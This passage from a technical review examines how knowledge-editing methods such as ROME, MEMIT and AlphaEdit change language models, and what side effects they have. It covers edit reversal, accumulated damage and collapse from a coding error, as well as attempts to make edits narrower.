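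To test this, they looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many edits. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits and kept the edited matrix $\hat W_i$ from each. They then trained one mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones the same size as $\hat W_i$, and multiplied the two entry by entry. A one keeps a weight and a zero removes it. During training, the entries could take values between zero and one so that gradient descent could adjust them. The loss for an edit from old object $o$ to new object $o_*$ is

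$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\; r-0.1) + \max\!\left(0,\; 3-\log\frac{P_K(o\mid x)}{P_K(o_*\mid x)}\right).$$

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original model's. The second penalises the mask if the share $r$ of weights it removes exceeds 10%. The third penalises the mask unless the old object is at least $e^3$ (about 20) times as probable as the new one.

Holmov and colleagues tested the mask on 1,700 other edits with the same ten relations. They also trained masks for MEMIT, using 1,000 facts for training and 1,000 for testing, and masked only one of the edited layers. An edit counts as reversed if the old object is again more probable than the new one. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

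| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Original top word restored | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
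| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The 82% reversal rate for ROME in GPT-2 XL is high, given that the unedited model preferred the old object on only about 78% of edit prompts in Meng and colleagues' tests. The mask can't have memorised the answers to the unseen edits, but it might have learned to favour common answers to the ten relations, since the 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old objects. However, it also reversed 77% of edits with ten new relations in GPT-2 XL, and 59% in Llama 3.2.

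Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed 4.55 to the score of the new answer, compared with 0.13 for the old answer in the original model. This 35-fold difference is in the direct contribution to one word's score, not in the length of the block's output vector. Attention contributions rose sharply in the layers above. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention contributions rose much later, around layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed the extra attention contributions in both models.

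When they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They concluded that excess attention is necessary for edits to succeed.

### What the mask does and does not explain

The fall in attention is weak evidence that edits work through attention. If the mask removes the edited signal at its source, later attention has less of it to carry, whatever made the edit succeed. Patching the attention weights, as Wang and colleagues did, is a more direct test because it leaves the edited vector in place.

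The mask also removes more than the edit. If $\Delta W$ is the change made by ROME, the weights that the mask deletes are

$$(W+\Delta W)\odot(1-K),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This includes the original weights $W$ at those positions. Only 18% of the deleted weights were ones that ROME had changed a lot, and by Holmov and colleagues' measure the average change at deleted positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask may therefore work largely by deleting original weights that the edited signal depends on, or whose loss offsets it.

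A cleaner test would return the selected weights to their original values instead of setting them to zero. Holmov and colleagues made this comparison only for simpler ways of choosing weights. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring them did, so deleting original weights can contribute to the reversal. Still, the learned mask removes unusually few weights for its effect. Zeroing the weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits, but required removing 30% of the matrix.

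Different edits could also depend on the same weights for reasons unrelated to attention. Every ROME edit in a model multiplies its key by the same matrix $C^{-1}$, and the keys of different subjects may have a common component. Every search for a value also passes through the same later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed weights mainly from a few of the weight matrix's 1,600 output dimensions, and for one dimension it removed 74.6% of the weights. Those dimensions may matter for much of what the model does, not only for how later heads respond to edits.

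The drop to 38% also does not show that excess attention is necessary. More than a third of the edits still succeeded, and some should fail even if attention plays no special role. ROME's formula relies on the whole matrix to return the new value, so with a tenth of the weights missing, the matrix will generally return something else. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop to expect from missing weights alone.

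An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the same. In 100 ROME edits of GPT-2 XL, they blocked gradients through the attention weights, so the search could not directly optimize for more attention to the subject. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 0.95. For this half, the score on other subjects after the edit statement was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME and 56.0% before editing. In the harder half, the new answer was still more probable than the old one in 71.4% of cases, down from 98.4%. Attention to the subject may still have increased as a by-product, but many edits evidently work without a search that optimizes for it.

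### Whether the old fact survives

The mask is better evidence that edits leave the old fact in the model. The masked model gave the original top answer for most unseen edits, so enough information to produce those answers must have survived. ROME does replace the matrix's old output at the edited key, but the information could survive in other layers. That would fit Hase and colleagues' idea that an edit overrides what the rest of the model supplies. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which ROME doesn't change.

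Old answers can also return without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, after an edit that replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president, the added text might be "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The other two kinds were a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer and the old answer repeated several times.

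When the Wikipedia summary was placed before the prompt, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit edits, 70.3% after PMET, 55.0% after ROME and 52.8% after MEMIT. Xie and colleagues had kept only prompts on which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND returned to the old answer, so these figures don't show how often edits fail in general. The added text also contains or describes the old object, so the model may sometimes be copying a word from it instead of recalling a fact. Adding text about a third object, neither the old nor the new answer, would help to distinguish copying from recall.

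The added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token in the early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one there. The old answer gained its lead at the end of the prompt, where some attention heads in later layers added it. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent of these heads in Llama 3 8B after ROME edits, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations of model and editing method they tested, so these heads explain only part of the effect.

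Later attention can therefore carry either the old answer or the new one. An edit strengthens the new answer at the subject, but another part of the text, or weights the edit didn't change, can still supply the old one. So excess attention probably doesn't only suppress old facts.

### Two kinds of sharing

The model uses the edited matrix to recall many facts, so an edit can cause errors even in a text that never mentions the edited subject, if that text's keys overlap with the subject's. Different edits also rely on the same later attention heads. These heads can spread errors without any overlap between keys, but only in a text that mentions the subject.

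In GPT-J, Wang and colleagues' penalty raised the score on other subjects by 19 points when the prompt began with the edit statement, but by less than one point when the prompt didn't mention the edited subject. Protecting other keys would have the opposite limitation, helping little when the prompt mentions the edited subject.

Questions about the edited subject involve both problems, because facts about the same subject share a key. Returning attention to normal can't bring back information that the edited vector no longer contains, which is probably why the penalty undid so little of the damage on these questions.

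## How damage grows with the size and number of edits

Because the overlap ratio depends only on the keys, doubling an edit's change to the output for its own key also doubles the shifts in other outputs. Each further edit to the same matrix adds its own shifts. Damage should therefore grow with both the size and the number of edits, and it generally does. However, some of the worst failures in early experiments came from an error in ROME's code.

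### Larger edits in an artificial world

The size of an ordinary edit is hard to measure because there is no agreed distance between "Paris" and "Rome" as answers. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer on invented facts with a built-in distance between answers. They arranged 2,048 entities around a circle in three different random orders. In each order, eight relations link each entity to the four nearest entities on each side.

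After training on random walks through these facts, the model recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen and did about as well on withheld facts it could infer. For example, if B is A's clockwise neighbour, A must be B's anticlockwise neighbour. The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched their order on the circle.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace single correct answers with entities one to four places away. To measure how much an edit distorted the ring, they computed

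$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}}\rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{original}}\rVert},$$

where each $D$ is a table of the distances between all pairs of entity vectors. The table gives average results. The middle columns show the loss of accuracy on facts from the edited order and from an order that the edit did not involve.

| Places moved | Loss, edited order | Loss, uninvolved order | Distortion $R$, edited order |
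|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67.0 points | 67.0 points | 21.9 |
| 3 | 77.1 points | 76.1 points | 26.2 |
| 4 | 77.9 points | 77.9 points | 27.9 |

Damage increased with the distance an edit moved an answer, but not in proportion to it. Moving the answer by one place did little harm, while moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. The order not involved in the edit was damaged as much as the edited one. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points. MEMIT did less damage than ROME, but using it to move an answer three places still lowered accuracy on the two other orders by 57 and 64 points.

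Across edits that corrected mistakes, distortion of the model's representations explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering" and think it causes the loss, though they don't claim to have proved this. A large change to the weights could also cause both the distortion and the lost accuracy. Testing random weight changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

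The size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to real language models. This transformer had two layers and represented its 2,048 entities with vectors of 24 dimensions, so their directions had to overlap heavily. In GPT-2 XL, whose vectors have 1,600 dimensions, single ROME edits lowered the neighbourhood score only slightly.

The trend did appear in a larger model, though. Llama 3 8B Instruct represents the months as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to write 36 false facts about the months into the model, in batches of four. The correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is "September", and the edits moved such answers back by one, two or three months. The further they moved the answers, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Nishi and colleagues report similar results for Mamba, which doesn't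 use attention. The number of edits was the same at each distance, so it can't explain the trend, but larger changes to the weights might.

### Single edits that break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit the facts in CounterFact one at a time, starting from the original model each time. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity rose above 1,000, from an original value between 37 and 68. Of the dataset's 21,919 facts, editing any one of 77 made GPT-2 XL collapse. The count was 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. After the most damaging edit, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 51.9% on a test of physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%, and from 61.4% to zero on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

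Standard specificity tests can miss such a collapse. One edit, which made GPT-2 XL name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product called Motion, passed the specificity test but raised perplexity to 6,275. Another made the model place Vanderbilt University's headquarters in Toronto. It failed the test, yet perplexity was unchanged at 68.4.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its code. The formula uses one key throughout: $k_*$, the average over several random prefixes. The code used this average in some places and the key for the prompt without a prefix, $k_0$, in others. The update it applied was

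$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_0}.$$

The denominator is $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ when the same key is used in both places, and this is always positive. If the two keys differ, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for facts whose edits caused a collapse and 9.60 for other facts.

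The two keys differed most when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its internal vectors are very different from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from this position, so the average key no longer resembles the key without a prefix. Llama 2 usually avoids the problem because it places a special marker at the start of every text. All 21 facts that broke Llama 2 had subjects ending in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues did not find out why this mattered.

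Using the average key throughout prevented the collapses. On the facts that had caused them, the highest perplexity in GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the original 68.8. But only 5.2% of these edits produced the new answer. The corrected update stores the new value at the average key, which the model doesn't produce when the text begins with the subject. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the test prompts, every edit succeeded, but only 16.9% also worked on reworded prompts.

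The coding error explains why a few updates were so large, but it doesn't explain the ordinary side effects of editing, which the corrected version of ROME still has. An update that large is likely to cause general damage because the model uses the edited matrix for every text.

### How the changes add up

How much a series of edits affects an unedited fact depends on whether the shifts caused by each edit point the same way. If they do, their sum grows in proportion to the number of edits. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows roughly with the square root of that number.

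In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much ROME changed the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL. The sum of the absolute changes to its weights was about 7 times as large after 15 edits as after one. This ratio would be about 4 if the edits made unrelated changes of equal size, and 15 if they made identical changes. The edits therefore seem to have partly reinforced one another, although differences in their size could also affect the ratio. A single edit changed 10% of the weights by more than 17.1% of their original values, and after 15 edits, 52.2% of the weights had changed by that much.

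The matrix also tends to get larger, as measured by its norm $\lVert W\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME's formula gives

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_n^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2},$$

where $W_n$ is the matrix after $n$ edits, $k_n$ is the key for the latest edit, $v_n^{\text{old}}$ is the matrix's output for it just before the edit, and $v_n^{\text{new}}$ is the output afterwards. The norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

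Each increase in a weight matrix's norm can also make the next increase larger. A larger matrix gives longer outputs, so the value that the next edit replaces will tend to be longer too. If every new value is longer than the old one by a similar factor, the norm grows exponentially. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts such growth and finds that measured norms fit the prediction. If each edit increased the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm would grow by a factor of about 1.6 after 1,000 edits and 12 after 5,000.

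*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that, over a series of up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. These norms increased with every edit, while those of matrices in other layers stayed the same. This growth is a plausible source of general damage, because much larger outputs from a few layers could outweigh the rest of the residual stream.

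The norm of an edited weight matrix is a poor measure of damage on its own. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) shows that multiplying the matrix by random rotations keeps its norm almost constant. But a large random rotation would still change nearly all the matrix's outputs, which could stop the model from working.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

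Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long series of edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and tested the models along the way. They used the original ROME code and never edited the same subject twice. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model gradually forgot earlier edits. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all earlier edits, fail at other tasks, and stop responding properly to new edits.

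A single edit caused the sudden collapse. It disabled the model just as thoroughly when the researchers made it first, without the earlier edits. Such edits moved the matrix about 400 times as far as ordinary ones, and *Rebuilding ROME* later attributed them to the coding error.

When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model forgot a little over a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, but it collapsed after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such damage when it was made first. MEMIT also can't fail in the same way as ROME's code, because its formula for a single edit has a denominator of at least 1. This collapse is therefore better evidence than ROME's that damage accumulates. The researchers suggest that the edited layers drift so far from their original weights that the rest of the model can no longer use their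 output.

Correcting ROME's code prevented the sudden collapse but not the gradual loss. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli compared 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J with the same edits made one after another. For prompts about other subjects, the last column gives the average probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the edit's new answer.

| GPT-J, CounterFact | Edit success | Neighbourhood score | Average margin |
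|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9% | 75.8% | 10.3 points |
| Corrected code, separate edits | 99.7% | 80.6% | 26.0 points |
| Original code, 5,000 in a row | 62.4% | 52.1% | −0.1 points |
| Corrected code, 5,000 in a row | 97.9% | 59.5% | 0.2 points |

With the corrected code, the model still gave the new answer to nearly all the edit prompts after 5,000 edits. But specificity had fallen so far that, on prompts about other subjects, the right answer was on average barely more probable than the wrong one.

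### Loss of general abilities

Most early tests of side effects checked whether an edit changed other facts. Gu and colleagues instead tested eight unrelated tasks, including mathematical word problems, summarisation, dialogue and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They edited GPT-2 XL and the first two generations of Llama with four methods. Performance tended to fall as the number of ROME edits grew, and it usually fell when MEMIT wrote more facts in one batch. Knowledge Neurons did much more damage, with a single edit bringing Llama 1 close to zero on every task.

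The coding error probably doesn't account for the decline with ROME, because Gu and colleagues took their edits from ZSRE, and Gupta and colleagues found no single edit in that dataset that disabled a model. Gu and colleagues also reduced the damage on most tasks by keeping only the 40% of weight changes that were largest relative to the original weights. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, but the result supports the idea that the amount of change matters.

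How quickly abilities decline also depends on which facts are edited and on the editing method. Yang and colleagues made 107 successive edits to Llama 2 7B, using either ordinary facts or "hard" ones, each of which had broken at least one of their three models when edited alone with ROME.

| Edits to Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 68.1% | 18.6% |
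| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| ROME, hard facts | $1.2\times10^{11}$ | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT, hard facts | 68,500 | 0% | 0.1% |

On ordinary facts, ROME did little damage, while MEMIT removed most of the model's ability to answer factual questions. In GPT-J, ROME had done more damage than MEMIT. Neither the number of edits nor the choice of editor is therefore enough to predict how much a model will degrade.

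*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links the loss of general abilities to particular parts of the edited matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with its own strength. In Llama 3 8B, general abilities were concentrated in the strongest pairs, which successive edits increasingly distorted. This explanation is more specific than the growth of the norm, because a change of the same size should do more harm along a direction that many tasks use.

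### Longer series with newer editors and models

The 2024 experiments mostly used models that are now old, and later editors can handle longer series of edits. AlphaEdit limits the growth of the norm better than MEMIT, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* introduces REVIVE and tests it on up to 20,000 edits. But older methods remain common baselines, and newer ones can still fail after far fewer edits.

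In a 2026 test by Singh, ROME's retention (the share of earlier edits that still worked) and specificity both fell to zero within 25 successive edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT kept both at 100% in GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. ROME can fail this quickly, but 25 edits is not a general limit. Llama 2 was almost undamaged after 107 ordinary ROME edits, and GPT-J still gave the new answer after 5,000 edits with the corrected code. Singh's set-up may also have contributed to the failures, since ROME succeeded on only 20% of single CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, where other researchers report nearly 100%.

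Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to newer models and measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.8% to 27.5%, and MEMIT reduced Mistral-7B's to 24.3%. The edits still succeeded, and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. Anand used the editors' published settings, except that the covariance matrix came from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000, which may have made the editors less stable.

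The order of the edits mattered a great deal. When Anand applied AlphaEdit to the same 1,000 facts in two other orders, the MMLU scores were 24.5% and 51.8%. The number of separate updates may matter too. The score was 22.8% with batches of 50 facts and 57.5% with batches of 200, but there was only one run of each, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Judging evidence after 1,000 edits

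Anand's main experiment tests for a kind of damage that can occur even when MMLU scores stay steady. Many systems give a language model retrieved documents along with a question, and when a document contradicts the model's memory, the model has to answer from one or the other. Anand tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits involved. For each fact, Anand gave the model passages that supported its answer from memory, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a claim with unsupported authority.

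For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, Anand compared the probabilities of the alternative answer and the remembered one:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c).$$

A high score means the model favours the alternative over its memory, and a low score means the reverse. If the model distinguishes between facts, the scores should vary widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, their spread on false claims shrank by 38%. Random weight changes matched in size to an editor's reduced the spread by only 2%.

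Less varied scores aren't necessarily worse, so Anand also tested whether the model was still more confident when it was right. The test measures the error rate on the model's most confident answers, gradually includes less confident ones, and averages the error rate over all these cut-offs. MEMIT raised this average by 10.2 percentage points, while the matched random changes raised it by 0.5. Random changes severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.3% raised it by 8.8 points, still less than MEMIT, so general damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

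The paper's title says that this happens without a loss of accuracy. That is only roughly true of MEMIT, which lowered the MMLU score from 62.8% to 60.5%, or to 57.3% with the edits in a different order. A gentle form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights, left the score exactly the same. It still raised the average error rate by 10.7 points, so the problem isn't unique to ROME-style edits. But it also tripled the model's perplexity, so an unchanged MMLU score doesn't mean that the model was undamaged.

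When the model wrote its own answers using retrieved documents, its accuracy also fell after the MEMIT edits, from 59.2% to 45.4%. This test was deliberately hard, because every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one.

To find where the effect arose, Anand saved MEMIT's changes to five down-projection matrices and added different combinations of them to the original model. Any one change alone left the spread of the scores within 3% of its original value, while all five together reduced it by 38%. Leaving out any one of the five undid about half of the effect. Testing layers one at a time would have missed the problem. The result doesn't show whether the damage requires changes in several layers or just a large enough total change, because changing only one layer also makes the total change smaller. Applying all five changes at a fifth of their strength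 would help distinguish the two.

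## How far edits can be made narrower

An edit can change other answers in several ways, and most remedies prevent only one of them. Some remedies protect the keys of other facts in the edited matrix. Others change smaller parts of the model, keep the new fact outside the weights, or train the model so that a capability is located in weights known in advance. Wang and colleagues' penalty on excess attention helps mainly when the text mentions the edited subject. Choosing a layer by its gradients mostly makes edits more reliable.

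### Protecting the keys of other facts

ROME and MEMIT discourage changes along input directions that ordinary text uses heavily. AlphaEdit forbids them. It splits the covariance matrix $C$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sampled keys use it:

$$C = U\Sigma U^\top, \qquad P = U_0U_0^\top .$$

The columns of $U_0$ are the directions with eigenvalues close to zero. Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only its part along these directions. AlphaEdit allows only changes of the form $\Delta P$ to the weight matrix, so if $Pk = 0$ for a stored key $k$, the weight matrix returns the same output for $k$ however large the edit is.

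Within this limit, AlphaEdit looks for the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 ,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The second term protects the earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. For a single edit with no earlier ones, the solution is

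$$\Delta P = \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(Pk_*)^\top}{\lambda + k_*^\top P k_*},$$

and the overlap ratio for another key $k$ becomes

$$\frac{k_*^\top P k}{k_*^\top P k_*}.$$

The projection replaces $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula. In the example with two-dimensional keys, the edited key was $(1,0)$, the common key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the rare key $(0.8, -0.6)$. If AlphaEdit protects the common key, only the rare key's direction is left, and $Pk_* = (0.64, -0.48)$. The ratio for the common key falls from 0.08 with ROME's weighting to exactly 0, while the ratio for the rare key rises from 1.19 to $0.8/0.64 = 1.25$. If AlphaEdit also protected the rare key, no direction would be left and the edit would be impossible.

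Protection also makes edits larger. When $\lambda$ is negligible, the size of the weight change is inversely proportional to the length of $Pk_*$. If a new key of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a protected key, only 0.14 of its length remains, and the change must be about seven times as large as without protection. A larger $\lambda$ limits the change, but then the edit falls short of its target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues find in *AlphaEdit+* that AlphaEdit performs poorly when new and existing knowledge conflict, and they relax the constraint to allow the edit.

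In practice, even the protected keys are not fully safe. A large sample of keys uses every direction at least slightly, so a true null space, in which all the eigenvalues are exactly zero, may not exist. AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero. If $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the sample and the largest eigenvalue treated as zero is $\varepsilon$, the average squared shift in the outputs for the sampled keys can be as large as

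$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 .$$

This leak grows with the size of the total change. AlphaEdit also computes $P$ only once, from the original model. Edits to lower layers then change the keys that reach higher layers, so these keys are no longer quite the ones that $P$ protects.

### What the reproduction of AlphaEdit found

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's main experiment with the published code, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. Edit success, generalisation and specificity closely matched the original results. They then continued to 10,000 edits. Each pair of figures in the table gives edit success and the neighbourhood score.

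| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% / 89.5% | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% / 83.4% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% / 78.1% | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% / 87.1% | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |

Even where AlphaEdit works as published, it affects the model's answers about similar subjects. Llama 3 8B lost 20 points on the neighbourhood score after 2,000 edits. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured a loss of only about 2 points when they wrote 2,000 facts into the same model in a single batch, so much of the harm may come from applying the edits in succession.

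Both scores compare the probabilities of two objects, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%. All four models were close to that after 5,000 edits. But accumulating damage doesn't easily explain GPT-J's recovery to 97.8%. AlphaEdit's formula discourages changes to earlier edits, but nothing in it would restore edits the model had already lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so 5,000 edits shouldn't be taken as a firm limit.

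General abilities declined too, most clearly in Llama 3 8B. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages. After about 5,000 edits, it also did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

The edited models often produced incoherent text, even when their edit scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the code that generates text in batches. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

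AlphaEdit's results varied across newer models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 99.8% of edits and lowered the neighbourhood score by only 4 points. In Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded on 45.3% and lowered the score by 31 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP block. This could explain why edits fail, but not why they lower the neighbourhood score so much. If the matrix's output for a protected key stays the same, the normalised output is unchanged too. Phi-3 scored close to 50% on both measures even before editing, so little can be learned about AlphaEdit from its results.

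### Choosing which keys to protect

AlphaEdit normally computes its projection from Wikipedia text, so it can protect only the directions that such text uses. *Moir* traces the loss of mathematical and programming ability to this choice of text. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, a model with public training data, accuracy was 35.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 14.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. When the covariance matrix was computed from a sample of the model's own training mixture instead, the scores were 48.5% and 23.8%, though the quality of the edits was modestly lower.

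Most developers do not publish their training data, so the method has the model generate the sample. It starts each text with one random token, lets the model continue, and collects the keys. Without the random token, instruction-tuned models tend to begin with stock phrases such as "Certainly!", which gives a narrow sample. Generation takes about two hours per model. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy was 79.9% with self-generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia text.

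A better sample cannot protect other facts about the edited subject, because they share the subject's key and the overlap ratio is therefore 1 for any $P$. This helps explain why, in Huang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit corrupted most of the facts that should have stayed the same.

### Editing neurons and output vectors

An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its output vector, one column of the down-projection matrix. If an editor changes only $v_i$, the block's output shifts by $a_i\,\Delta v_i$ on every text. The overlap ratio for another text is the neuron's activation there divided by its activation on the edited prompt. This edit changes few weights, but it affects every text on which the neuron's activation is nonzero.

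Circuits made of neurons are more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole blocks, but few of the same neurons appear in the circuits for different prompts. Editing a handful of neurons may therefore fail to change the model's answer for many wordings of the same fact. Knowledge Neurons, a method that edits a small number of neurons, seldom succeeded in GPT-2 XL and still severely damaged Llama 1.

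*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses output vectors for a different purpose, to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. For example, a model may complete the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* word for word. The method changes the output vectors of the responsible neurons so that the next word of the passage gets a lower score and other words' scores change as little as possible. Setting those neurons to zero would instead remove everything they contribute, including to other texts.

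Let $u_t$ be the direction that determines the score of token $t$, and let the matrix $W_U$ hold these directions for the whole vocabulary. If the editor asks for a change of $\delta$ in the neuron's contribution to that score, the least-squares solution is

$$\Delta v_i = \delta\,(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t, \qquad c_t = u_t^\top(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t ,$$

where $c_t$ is the fraction of the requested change that the token gets. This is the problem of overlapping keys again, now on the output side. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an editor can't move one token's score without moving others. The formula implies that the squared changes to all other tokens' scores add up to $(1-c_t)/c_t$ times the squared change to the target's, or four times as much when $c_t$ is 0.2.

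Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced from memory. For each passage, they chose the positions where an edit of a given size should suppress the text most, and made at most five updates to output vectors. They then tried to recover the passage by generating 21 outputs with different decoding methods. The model still reproduced 24.5% of the passages, compared with 32.0% after editing with REVS, an earlier method that made about 376 updates per passage. With 20 updates, the figure fell to 2.1%.

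Accuracy on general tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. But Hakimi and colleagues also tested other texts where the suppressed word was the right continuation and the original model had predicted it. Five updates damaged 19.3% of these predictions and 20 updates damaged 53.3%, compared with 4.1% for REVS. REVS changed far more vectors but did less of this kind of damage, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how narrow an edit is.

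The edits also did more damage as they accumulated. After 50 passages with five updates each, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100, it had risen by an average of 52.9, with a range of 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order of the edits. With REVS, the average rise was 2.1. REVS also suppressed more of the passages on the three other models tested, the largest of which had 7 billion weights.

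### Choosing components by what they write

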